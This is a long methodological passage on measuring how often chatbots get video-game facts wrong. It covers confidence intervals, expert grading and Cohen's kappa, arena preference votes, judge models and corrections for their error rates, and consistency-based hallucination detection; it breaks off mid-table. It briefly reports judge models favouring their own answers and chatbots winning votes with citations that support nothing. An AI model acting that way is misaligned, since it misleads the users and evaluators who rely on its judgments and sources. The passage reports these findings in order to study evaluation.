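Even if a program always grades the same answers the same way, the score is uncertain because the test contains only some of the questions the evaluator could have asked. GPT-5.6-sol gave fully correct answers to 29 of Ashok and colleagues' 100 questions about Pokémon Prism. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, it might have got 24 or 35.

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If an evaluator repeated a test many times with fresh questions and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true score, meaning the one it would get on all questions of that kind. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a share of right answers. For a share *p* of *n* questions, its two ends are

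(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.29 and *n* = 100, the middle of the interval is 0.298 and each end lies 0.088 away from it. The interval therefore runs from about 21% to 39%.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same result here but fails when *p* is close to 0 or 1. GPT-5.6-sol got all 100 questions about Pokémon Red right, so the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 100 correct answers don't prove that the model never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval is about 96% to 100%.

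Intervals also show that a very short quiz can establish little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered all five of Cui and colleagues' questions about MicroRTS, which is compatible with a true score from 57% to 100%. For the models that got none right, the interval is 0% to 43%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 8% on Pokémon Brown and 16% on Prism. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, which barely includes zero, so the model may be no better on Prism.

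An evaluator can narrow the interval by generating more questions, which takes little work with game tables. If a model got 290 of 1,000 questions right, the interval would narrow to between 26% and 32%. However, the formula assumes that the questions are independent. A thousand questions about only ten units would violate that assumption, because a model that knows nothing about a unit will probably fail every question about it. An evaluator should therefore spread the questions over many units and treat all the questions about one unit as a group when calculating the interval.

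If the test covers every row of the table, chance no longer affects which questions the model gets. The model's answers may still vary between runs, so the evaluator should run the test several times.

### Free text and multiple choice

Players usually get answers in paragraphs, which are hard to check accurately by program. In MicroRTS, a Base has 10 hit points and also costs 10 resources. If a model is asked for the hit points and mentions only the cost, a program that searches its answer for "10" will mark it correct. Negation causes the opposite mistake. A program that searches for ability names would mark the correct statement "The Orbital Command does not have Salvage" as a misattribution. Requiring a strict answer format prevents both errors, but the test then measures only short answers, which may not predict how often the model errs in full ones.

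Multiple-choice answers are easy for a program to read, but a model that guesses blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 29% would therefore mean that it knows about 5% of the answers, while the same score on questions that are hard to guess would mean that it knows nearly 29%. Even 5% may be too high, because a model can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer.

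Game tables are a good source of wrong options for multiple-choice questions. If a question asks about the Orbital Command's abilities, a program can use the abilities of other Terran buildings as wrong options, which directly tests for misattribution. But no multiple-choice test can measure how often a model invents things, because the model can only pick from the names it is given.

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions about unit-ability pairs is that a model can get a very high score by always answering "no" if the evaluator draws the pairs at random. Most possible pairs are false, since a typical unit has only a few of the game's hundreds of abilities. The test needs roughly equal numbers of true and false pairs, and even then guessing scores about 50%.

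No published test of chatbots' memory for game facts seems to follow the whole procedure, from game files to automatic marking. Cui and colleagues came close, since all ten of their questions have numerical answers, but they took the facts from wikis and don't say how they compared the answers. *Game-RL* (2025) uses games to produce large numbers of questions with verifiable answers, but these test reasoning about images, not memory for facts.

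Other tests use part of the method but leave the matching to language models. The test by He and colleagues requires exact numbers and correctly spelled names. A program could enforce both rules on short answers, but the test uses a judge model. Robertson and colleagues take their facts from a database and let the tested model write about 200 words. Their automatic grading agreed with people 79% of the time on whether an answer described the right subject and 88% of the time on individual facts. That is reasonable for free text, but a program grading a list of numbers would have an error rate far below the roughly 12% found for individual facts.

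### Rules that combine

A more serious objection is that a table of units and abilities leaves out much of how a game works. The docs.rs table lists the target of Extra Supplies as "Unit", although the ability works only on a Supply Depot. A program that relied only on this table would accept the claim that a player can use the ability on a soldier. The fields for the ability's effects are empty, so the program couldn't check claims about what it does either.

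Exceptions are especially likely to be missing. The Viper, a flying unit, has an ability called Abduct that pulls another unit towards it. Patch 5.0.14 made the Mothership, a large ship, immune to Abduct. Patch 5.0.15 also protected Siege Tanks in siege mode, and patch 5.0.16 removed that protection. A row that gave only Abduct's range and the kind of target it needs would be the same in all three versions, even though the right answer to "Can a Viper abduct a sieged tank?" changed twice.

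More of this information is in the game's files. StarCraft II's editor has 87 catalogs of data, according to s2editor-guides' *Data Editor Introduction*, including separate ones for abilities, effects, requirements and validators (conditions the game checks). An evaluator who extracted and linked these catalogs could answer many questions that the simple table can't. This is much harder than reading one row, and a linking mistake would put the same error into the answer to every question that relied on the link.

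Another option is to test the answer in the game itself. A script could place a Viper beside a sieged tank, order it to use Abduct and record what happens. This would be as repeatable as a table lookup and would also cover interactions that nobody had documented. But somebody has to write a script for each kind of question, and the game has to allow programs to control it.

Advice is even harder to check this way. An Orbital Command starts with 50 energy and each of its three abilities uses 50, so the player can use only one right away. The forum post recommends the MULE, because the extra minerals help Terran players keep up with an opponent's production. A program can confirm the energy figures, but no row in the game's data records whether the MULE is the right choice.

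## Having people who know the game grade the answers

A person who has played a game can recognise a right answer however the chatbot words it. For the question about Gravel Town in Pokémon Brown, the reference answer from Ashok and colleagues is "Professor Tim meets the player and takes them to his laboratory". A player would see that "Tim finds you and brings you back to his lab" means the same thing, but a program that compares the two texts word by word would find little in common.

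More sophisticated text comparison doesn't necessarily help. They also ran BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning by comparing numerical representations of their words. On Pokémon Red, Gemma 4 31B averaged higher (0.526) than Claude Opus 5 (0.421), although people had marked 97 of Claude's 100 answers right and only 60 of Gemma's. The reference answers were mostly a few words long, so Claude may have scored lower because it answered in full sentences.

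A knowledgeable grader can also accept a right answer that the reference answer leaves out. If the question is what to give the thirsty guard in Pokémon Red and the reference answer lists only "Fresh Water", someone who knows the game would still accept "Lemonade".

Human graders who know the game are also good at catching misleading omissions. Suppose a chatbot, asked about StarCraft II under patch 5.0.15, recommends using the Viper's Abduct ability against Siege Tanks without mentioning that tanks in siege mode are immune. An experienced player would notice that the advice fails when the tanks are most dangerous.

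A grader can also try an undocumented interaction in the game by hand, without writing the script that a program would need. The grader should record the game's version number and repeat anything that depends on chance many times.

### How two studies did it

When Ashok and colleagues marked their 1,600 answers Right, Partially Right or Wrong, they ignored differences in wording, capitalization, formatting and the order of items. Only 32 answers, or 2%, were Partially Right, probably because each question asked for a single fact.

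Their account of the grading omits the number of graders, any measure of agreement between them, and whether they could see which model had written each answer. This hardly affects the main result. Even if all 32 partial answers had been one model's answers about ROM hacks, counting them as right would have raised its ROM-hack score by 16 points, and the smallest gap between official games and ROM hacks was 48.5 points. The missing details matter more for close comparisons. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got only four more ROM-hack questions right than Claude Opus 5, so a second grader who disagreed about a handful of answers could reverse their order.

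In the ChronoPlay study, He and colleagues had three experts grade 150 answers to check a judge model, which graded the rest. GPT-4o with retrieval wrote these 150 answers, 50 each about Dying Light 2, Dune: Awakening and PUBG Mobile. Each expert gave every answer a pass or fail for correctness and another for faithfulness, and the majority decided. The published percentages imply that 123 answers passed for correctness and 133 for faithfulness.

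They don't report how much the experts agreed in this exercise, or say whether the experts saw a reference answer. Under a majority vote, an answer that two of the three experts passed counts the same as one that all three passed. The experts also had to grade partly right answers as either pass or fail.

They documented a separate check more fully. Three veteran players followed a written guideline to review 210 of the test's own questions and reference answers, with the source documents on the same screen. The average score for correctness was between 92% and 97% depending on the game, so the reference answers contained some errors. Agreement among the players, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was very high, between 0.923 and 0.952. But they were checking reference answers against documents, which is probably easier than judging a chatbot's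 answer.

### A sound protocol

The evaluator should write the rubric, the rules for assigning marks, before anyone sees an answer. Here is a constructed example for the question about the HM from the captain of the S.S. Anne (reference answer: "HM01, Cut"):

| Chatbot's answer | Mark | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "He gives you Cut." | Right | The move's name is enough |
| "An HM that you'll need later." | Partially Right | True, but too vague to answer the question |
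| "HM01, which teaches Fly." | Wrong | A false statement about the item outweighs the right number |
| "I don't know." | Declined | The chatbot made no claim about the game |

Another evaluator might reasonably call the third answer Partially Right, but all graders need to apply the same rule to every model. For longer answers, the rubric also has to specify whether only harmful omissions count as errors. He and colleagues told their experts to be strict about correctness but to reject the list of game entities attached to a question only for clear errors, because opinions differ on which entities are relevant.

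The evaluator should then hide the models' names and shuffle the answers, because labels can affect graders' judgment. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. The same comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 when labeled "written by human" but only 2.40 with no label. Labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. The experiment didn't test the names of AI models, but a grader who expects a famous model to be right might be similarly lenient.

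Shuffling also protects against graders who become stricter over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports rising standards among people who judge chatbots. If a grader marked all of one model's answers in March and all of another's in June, a change in the grader's standards could look like a difference between the models.

Two people should grade each answer without discussing it. Anyone who marks an answer wrong should cite a source for the stated version of the game, such as a line in the patch notes or a recording of a test. If the two marks differ, a third person who knows the game reads the answer and the cited sources and decides. The evaluator should keep the original marks and use them to calculate how often the graders agreed, because the marks would always match after disputes were settled.

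### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that both graders marked the same way. This can be misleading, because two graders who mark nearly everything right will usually agree even if neither reads the answers. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, the numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is what the numerator would be if the graders agreed perfectly. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

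Suppose that two graders mark the same 100 answers:

| | Second grader: right | Second grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: right | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First grader: wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so *P*ₒ is 0.90. Each marks 85% right and 15% wrong, so the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each grader had marked half the answers right and they had still agreed on 90, *P*ₑ would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

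Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 that kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 be called "substantial", but they based their labels on opinion. Publishing the table as well is more informative. It shows, for instance, that the two graders agreed on only half of the 20 answers that at least one of them marked wrong, which is a serious disagreement if you want to know how often a chatbot is wrong.

Kappa is also undefined when both graders give every answer the same mark. If both had marked all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers about Pokémon Red right, *P*ₑ would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. An evaluator should therefore calculate kappa over several models and games together.

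Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way and works for more than two. He and colleagues' alphas are remarkable because their experts accepted more than 90% of the items, which makes chance agreement high. If they calculated alpha over all three kinds of judgment together, any two experts differed on about 1% of their marks or fewer.

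### Cost, old knowledge and persuasion

Human grading is slow. At 30 seconds each, 1,600 short answers take one person about 13 hours. If the answers are paragraphs that take ten minutes each to check, having two people grade all of them takes more than 500 hours in total, and every new model adds more grading. This is probably why He and colleagues had experts mark only 150 answers. With a sample that small, a pass rate of 82% has a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 87%.

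Graders can avoid some of this work. If several models give the same short answer to a question, the graders need to mark it only once. Two graders can also start by marking the same random sample, and if their agreement is high, one of them can grade the rest.

Graders may also misremember the game or know an older version. Someone who stopped playing StarCraft II before patch 5.0.14 might share the error in the docs.rs table and mark a Spore Crawler's current 300 hit points as wrong. Having to cite a source for a "wrong" mark would prevent this, since the grader would find the patch notes. But the same grader might mark the old value, 400, as right, and "right" marks don't require a source. A second grader who knows the same old version would make the same mistake, so kappa would be high even though both marks were wrong. Evaluators should therefore require sources for a random sample of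 the "right" marks too, or for all of them if the game changes often.

The third worry is that a fluent answer may persuade the grader even when it's wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators got worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge an AI's solutions to hard science and maths problems whose answers they couldn't check themselves. Half of the solutions were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of the solutions when they saw only the answer and 66.0% when they also saw an explanation arguing for it.

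Most of that increase came from right answers, though. The published figures imply that acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and about 4 points for wrong ones, and a 4-point rise is small for a study with 25 people in each group. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. So the study is only weak evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong answers. Unlike these participants, game graders can also look up the fact. The main danger is that a convincing paragraph makes this seem unnecessary, which is another reason to require sources for some of the "right" marks.

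### Preference votes and player ratings

Asking players which answer they prefer is cheaper than having experts grade the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before the site reveals the names. This blind voting has produced far more judgments than any panel of experts could. But voters don't have to check any facts, and a person who asks how to get past a door usually doesn't know the answer. A thumbs-up button in a chatbot has the same problem, because the player may press it before trying the advice.

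Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 of these votes in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, and accuracy had the largest effect of anything they measured. With style and model held equal, an answer that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy beat one that scored 3 about 73% of the time. But a perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Voters mostly reject bad answers but often miss smaller errors, which could easily include a wrong number or a misattributed ability in an otherwise good answer about a game.

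They also estimated that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, although this figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. The accuracy scores came from a judge model, whose mistakes may make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do.

Citations can also win votes without supporting anything. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A chatbot could therefore gain votes by linking to a wiki page that never mentions the item in question. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people did penalise answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. But readers can see that mismatch in the answer itself, while they have to open a cited page to check whether it supports a statement.

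Adjusting the votes for style doesn't make them a measure of factual accuracy. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text tended to win more often. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with other tests didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. One difficulty is that a longer answer may win because it is more complete.

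Votes do contain some information about ability. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, yet the ratings of ten models still had a correlation of 0.73 with their progress on benchmarks. An evaluator could reasonably use votes to find out which of two accurate chatbots players would rather read. But votes can't give an error rate, because a win shows only that a voter preferred one answer, and both answers may be wrong.

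## Having a second language model grade against a reference answer

A judge model can accept "Tim finds you and brings you back to his lab" as a match for the reference answer about Gravel Town, as a person would, and can grade thousands of answers overnight. It also needs less knowledge than the model it grades. For example, few models could answer from memory which Pokémon the player obtains in the Acqua Mines, an area of Pokémon Prism, but almost any model given the reference answer, Larvitar, can mark "You get a Larvitar there" as right and "You get a Geodude there" as wrong.

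This holds only if the judge compares the two texts. When a chatbot's answer contains something the reference answer doesn't cover, the judge has to rely on its own memory of the game, which may be no better than the chatbot's.

### What the judge receives

The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the chatbot's answer and a rubric. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the judge's task as deciding whether the chatbot's answer is correct with respect to the reference. The prompt also has to specify a format for the verdict so that a program can read it.

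The grading scale varies. *SENECA* (2026) has its judge rate an answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100. If a question has several reference answers, it keeps the highest rating. This rule would suit the question about the thirsty guard, because the evaluator could enter each drink the guard accepts as a separate reference.

ChronoPlay, a study by He and colleagues, uses three marks. The judge gives a 2 if every fact is right and the answer covers the whole question, and a 1 if the core facts are right but there are one or two very minor flaws. It gives a 0 for any significant error, several minor ones or a missing key point. The study then divides the marks by two, so that scores run from 0 to 1. An average score of 0.5 could mean that every answer got a 1, or that half got a 2 and half got a 0, so the average alone doesn't give an error rate. An evaluator who wants to report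 one should publish how many answers received each mark.

Their rubric also requires any information beyond the reference answer to be accurate and verifiable. This is meant to catch invented details in long answers, but the judge can't check those details against the reference. If a chatbot names the right weapon but adds a wrong damage figure, and the reference doesn't give the weapon's damage, the judge has to rely on its training data or the retrieved documents.

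The correctness prompt in their paper has slots for the question, the retrieved documents and the chatbot's answer, but none for the "ground truth answer" that the judge is supposed to compare with the chatbot's answer. The faithfulness prompt has the same three slots, so this may be a copying mistake. One result suggests that the judge did have the reference answer. On questions about crashes in PUBG Mobile, answers averaged 0.92 for faithfulness and only 0.09 for correctness, which would be odd if the judge had used the same documents for both scores. But the answers could also have repeated the documents accurately without solving the player's problem. Anyone who relies on the correctness scores should check the public code to see what the judge received.

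### A strict judge

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the judge on the 150 answers that it had written and their three experts had graded. They counted a 1 or a 2 from the judge as a pass. For correctness, they report an accuracy of 70.67%, a precision of 98.77% (the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed) and a recall of 65.04% (the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed).

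We can recover the counts from these figures. Let *a* be the number of answers that both the judge and the experts passed. The precision implies that the judge wrongly passed about 0.0125*a* answers, and the recall implies that it wrongly failed about 0.5375*a*, for a total of 0.55*a* mistakes. An accuracy of 70.67% means 44 mistakes in 150 answers, so *a* is 80.

| | Experts: pass | Experts: fail | Total |
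|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| Judge: fail | 43 | 26 | 69 |
| Total | 123 | 27 | 150 |

The experts passed 82% of the answers, while the judge, GPT-4o, passed 54%. A program that passed every answer would have agreed with the experts 82% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.38. The judge was also stricter than the experts on faithfulness, passing 108 answers where they passed 133.

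He and colleagues consider this strictness desirable because a wrong guide wastes a player's time. It does help when the judge is used as a filter, since a company that showed players only the answers this judge passed would have shown them one bad answer in 81. But it is a problem when the judge is used to measure how often a chatbot is wrong. The judge failed 46% of the answers, whereas the experts rejected 18%, so most of the answers it failed were acceptable.

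Strictness alone doesn't change how the models rank. If a judge fails the same share of every model's right answers and passes the same share of every model's wrong ones, the better model still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With the error rates in the table above, models with true scores of 90% and 80% would get about 59% and 53%.

The ranking of models can change if the judge grades some models more strictly than others. Even a rubric that applies the same rules to every model can cause this, because penalties for omissions most affect models that answer briefly, and penalties for unverifiable additions most affect models that write a lot. ChronoPlay's validation can't show whether this happened, because all 150 answers in it came from GPT-4o.

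### Judge and human marks for four models

Ashok and colleagues provide a better test of rankings, since they ran a judge model on the same 1,600 short answers about Pokémon games that people had marked. The table also gives the answers' BERTScores and their scores on BLEU-2, an older measure of text similarity. Each model answered 400 questions:

| Model | Right according to people | Right according to the judge | Mean BLEU-2 | Mean BERTScore |
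|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 258 (64.5%) | 213 (53.2%) | 0.291 | 0.557 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 (53.5%) | 197 (49.2%) | 0.157 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 214 (53.5%) | 148 (37.0%) | 0.173 | 0.455 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 145 (36.2%) | 102 (25.5%) | 0.140 | 0.440 |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tied when people graded their answers, but the judge model scored Claude 12 points higher. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the judge had the same error rates for both models, the difference would rarely exceed about 16 answers, and it was 49.

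Part of the shortfall comes from the judge marking more answers Partially Right. People used that mark 32 times across all four models, while the published scores imply that the judge used it 147 times. This can't explain the whole shortfall, though. The judge marked only 195 of Gemini's answers Right or Partially Right, so it must have marked at least 19 answers Wrong that people had marked Right.

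The judge was also much stricter on the ROM hacks than on the two official games. For the official games, people marked 697 answers right across the four models and the judge marked 593, or 85% as many. For the ROM hacks, people marked 134 right and the judge marked 67, or half as many.

The judge did much worse on obscure games, which suggests that comparing two texts may require some knowledge of the game. Perhaps the judge was less likely to accept a paraphrase when it didn't recognise the names. The ROM-hack questions may also have more open-ended answers, like the one about Gravel Town, which leave more room for disagreement. Or the human graders may have been too generous. The totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge that works well on Pokémon Red will work equally well on Pokémon Brown.

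Ashok and colleagues don't give the prompt for this check or name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether the judge came from the same developer as one of the four models. If it did, that might explain part of Claude's advantage over Gemini.

Neither similarity measure is a good substitute for a judge. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts how many of an answer's words and word sequences also appear in the reference. BLEU-2 multiplies the share of single words that match by the share of neighbouring word pairs that match, takes the square root, and lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference.

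The reference answer for Gravel Town is "Professor Tim meets the player and takes them to his laboratory". An answer that gets the professor's name wrong but is otherwise identical matches 10 of 11 words and 8 of 10 word pairs, and scores 0.85. The correct answer "Tim finds you and brings you back to his lab" matches on 4 of its 10 words and 1 of its 9 word pairs, and scores 0.19 after the deduction for length.

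BERTScore is more tolerant of synonyms, because it matches each word to the word closest in meaning in the other text and averages the similarities. But it can rate a wrong name as very similar to the right one, since both are names of professors. It also has to match every extra word in a long answer to a word in the reference, which may be only two words long.

This probably explains why Claude Opus 5 has the lowest BERTScore in the table, even though people graded Gemma 4 31B 17 points lower than Claude. People marked only 29% of GPT-5.6-sol's answers about Pokémon Brown right, yet those answers had an average BERTScore of 0.409, almost as high as Claude's nearly perfect answers about Pokémon Red. The judge model distorted the gaps between models, but it did rank GPT-5.6-sol first and Gemma last, as people did.

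An evaluator can prevent some of a judge's mistakes by using the judge only for answers that a simple program can't match. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), which tests models on search questions among other tasks, first checks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers, and GPT-5.6-luna judges only the answers that fail this check. The judge therefore can't reject a plain "Boulder Badge" when that is the reference answer. But a judge that is too strict about paraphrases will still reject them, because they fail the exact-match check.

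### What the judge already believes

Some judges work without a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the judge a maths problem and a solution and asks it to decide whether the solution is correct. This can work in maths, where the judge can redo the calculation. But a judge can't work out how many hit points a Spore Crawler has by reasoning, so without a reference it has to rely on its memory of StarCraft II.

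Judges without reference answers tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). The judges in both game studies were instead too strict. An evaluator therefore can't assume that judges are always too strict and raise every score to compensate.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a compromise in which the judge first answers the question, then uses that answer as the reference. This made judges much better at spotting wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. But a judge whose own answer was wrong could penalise correct ones. For game facts, this harm would outweigh the benefit, because judges are likely to be wrong about the same rare or recently changed facts as the chatbots they grade.

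Supplying a real reference answer removes most of this problem, but the judge can then reject correct answers that the reference omits, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out. If the reference for the thirsty guard lists only Fresh Water, a judge that follows it will mark the correct answer "Lemonade" wrong.

The judge may also fail to follow the reference because its own knowledge affects its verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* is about this kind of failure. Suppose the reference gives the Spore Crawler its current 300 hit points, but the judge's training text mostly gave the old value of 400. The judge might then pass an answer that says 400. An evaluator can test for this by writing a few deliberately false references and pairing each with an answer that agrees with it. A judge that only compares the texts will pass all of these answers, so each one it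 rejects is a sign that its own knowledge has interfered.

Judges can also favour their own answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* lists this self-preference as a known bias of judge models, citing work from 2024. In the ChronoPlay validation, GPT-4o graded its own answers and still failed 43 that the experts accepted, so it wasn't lenient overall. But it might have been even stricter with other models' answers, and GPT-4o scored highest for correctness in the study's comparison of six models. Having experts grade 50 answers from each of the other five would have shown whether the judge was equally strict with all six.

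Using several judges from different developers reduces the influence of any one model's preference for itself, but the judges can still share other preferences. In another part of the study, He and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 choose the clearest of four questions about a game. The judges consistently favoured questions written without a player's background in mind, and their choices differed notably from those of human experts. He and colleagues suspect the models prefer a direct style.

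### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its score. Let θ be the share of a chatbot's answers that are really right. The judge's *sensitivity*, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so the total share it passes is

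*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. People grade a random sample of the answers, the evaluator estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from those grades, and the judge model grades all the answers to give *p*.

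In the ChronoPlay validation, the judge's sensitivity was 80/123, or 0.650, and its specificity was 26/27, or 0.963. If the same judge passed 40% of a new set of answers from the same system, the corrected score would be (0.40 + 0.963 − 1) / (0.963 + 0.650 − 1), or about 59%.

That 59% is very uncertain because the specificity was estimated from only 27 wrong answers. The 95% Wilson interval for the specificity runs from about 82% to 99%, which gives corrected scores of 46% and 61% at the two ends. These figures don't include uncertainty in the sensitivity or in the judge's score. The problem is worse for accurate chatbots, because a random sample of their answers contains few wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also proposes choosing the hand-graded sample adaptively to shorten the interval.

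*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include all of this uncertainty. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A program then redrew the 82 papers at random 10,000 times, each time also varying these two rates at random and applying the formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For a game test, the program could redraw the units or items that the questions are about.

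The formula also assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the judge guesses at random, *q*₀ + *q*₁ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the sum is only slightly above 1, because a small error in either rate then changes the result a great deal.

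The correction can also fail when a judge reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one batch, the judge reported a failure rate of zero, and no correction could recover the true rate from that figure. If a judge finds no errors in a chatbot's answers about a game, somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

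An evaluator who compares several models needs a hand-graded sample for each one to estimate the judge's error rates, and probably separate samples for well-known and obscure games. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that using one set of error rates for every model assumes the judge errs alike on all of them. The Pokémon results contradict that assumption. Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge there never passed a wrong answer. It would then have passed 92% of Claude Opus 5's correct answers, 69% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's, and 81% of the two models' combined. Correcting both scores with the shared 81% would give Claude 61% and Gemini 46%, although people gave each of them 53.5%.

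With such samples, an evaluator can also use PPI++, another method described in the same paper. It takes the share of the sample that people marked right and adds λ times the judge's pass rate on all the answers minus its pass rate on the sample. For example, suppose people mark 100 of Gemini's 400 answers and find 54 right, while the judge passes 35 of those 100 and 37% of all 400. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 54 + (37 − 35), or 56%. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the judge's marks are only weakly related to people's, λ is close to zero and the judge hardly affects the result.

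## Using the model's own confidence as the measure

All the methods so far require someone to establish the right answer first, which takes the most work for obscure games and undocumented behaviour. An evaluator could skip this work if a model's output showed when it was guessing.

The consistency of a model's answers may show whether it has made something up. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". The model will nearly always continue the first with "footballer", but its choice of profession for John Smith depends largely on chance and may change if someone asks again. Similarly, if a chatbot has made up the damage of a weapon in a game, asking ten times should produce several different numbers, while a figure it remembers should stay the same.

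### Three ways to measure it

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right, either along with the answer or in a second message. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. It scored each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Confidence stated along with the answer scored 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. These scores are high, but they are based on only nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Claude.

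SelfCheckGPT measures how well a chatbot's answers to the same question agree. The evaluator saves one answer, then asks the question several more times with a setting that makes the output more random. A language model is used to check whether each new answer supports a given sentence of the saved one. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score.

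In the original experiment, Manakul and colleagues checked GPT-3 passages, mostly about people, against 20 extra answers. The passages' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgments of accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the checking model read an outside source, the opening of the real Wikipedia article, instead of the extra answers.

The third method, semantic entropy, groups the repeated answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated ten answers to each question and put two in the same group if each implied the other. "You get Cut" and "The captain gives you Cut" would go together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the entropy as

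*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. But the grouping can go wrong. "HM01, Cut" implies "Cut" but not the reverse, so a strict program might put two right answers in different groups and make the model look unsure.

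Farquhar and colleagues claimed only that their method detects errors that change from one attempt to the next. They warned that it doesn't help when a model has learned a consistent error from its training data.

### Nine wrong answers out of ten

Here is a constructed example in which an evaluator asks each of three questions ten times:

| Question | Ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
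|---|---|---|---|
| Which badge does Brock award in Pokémon Red? | Boulder Badge (10) | 100% | 0 |
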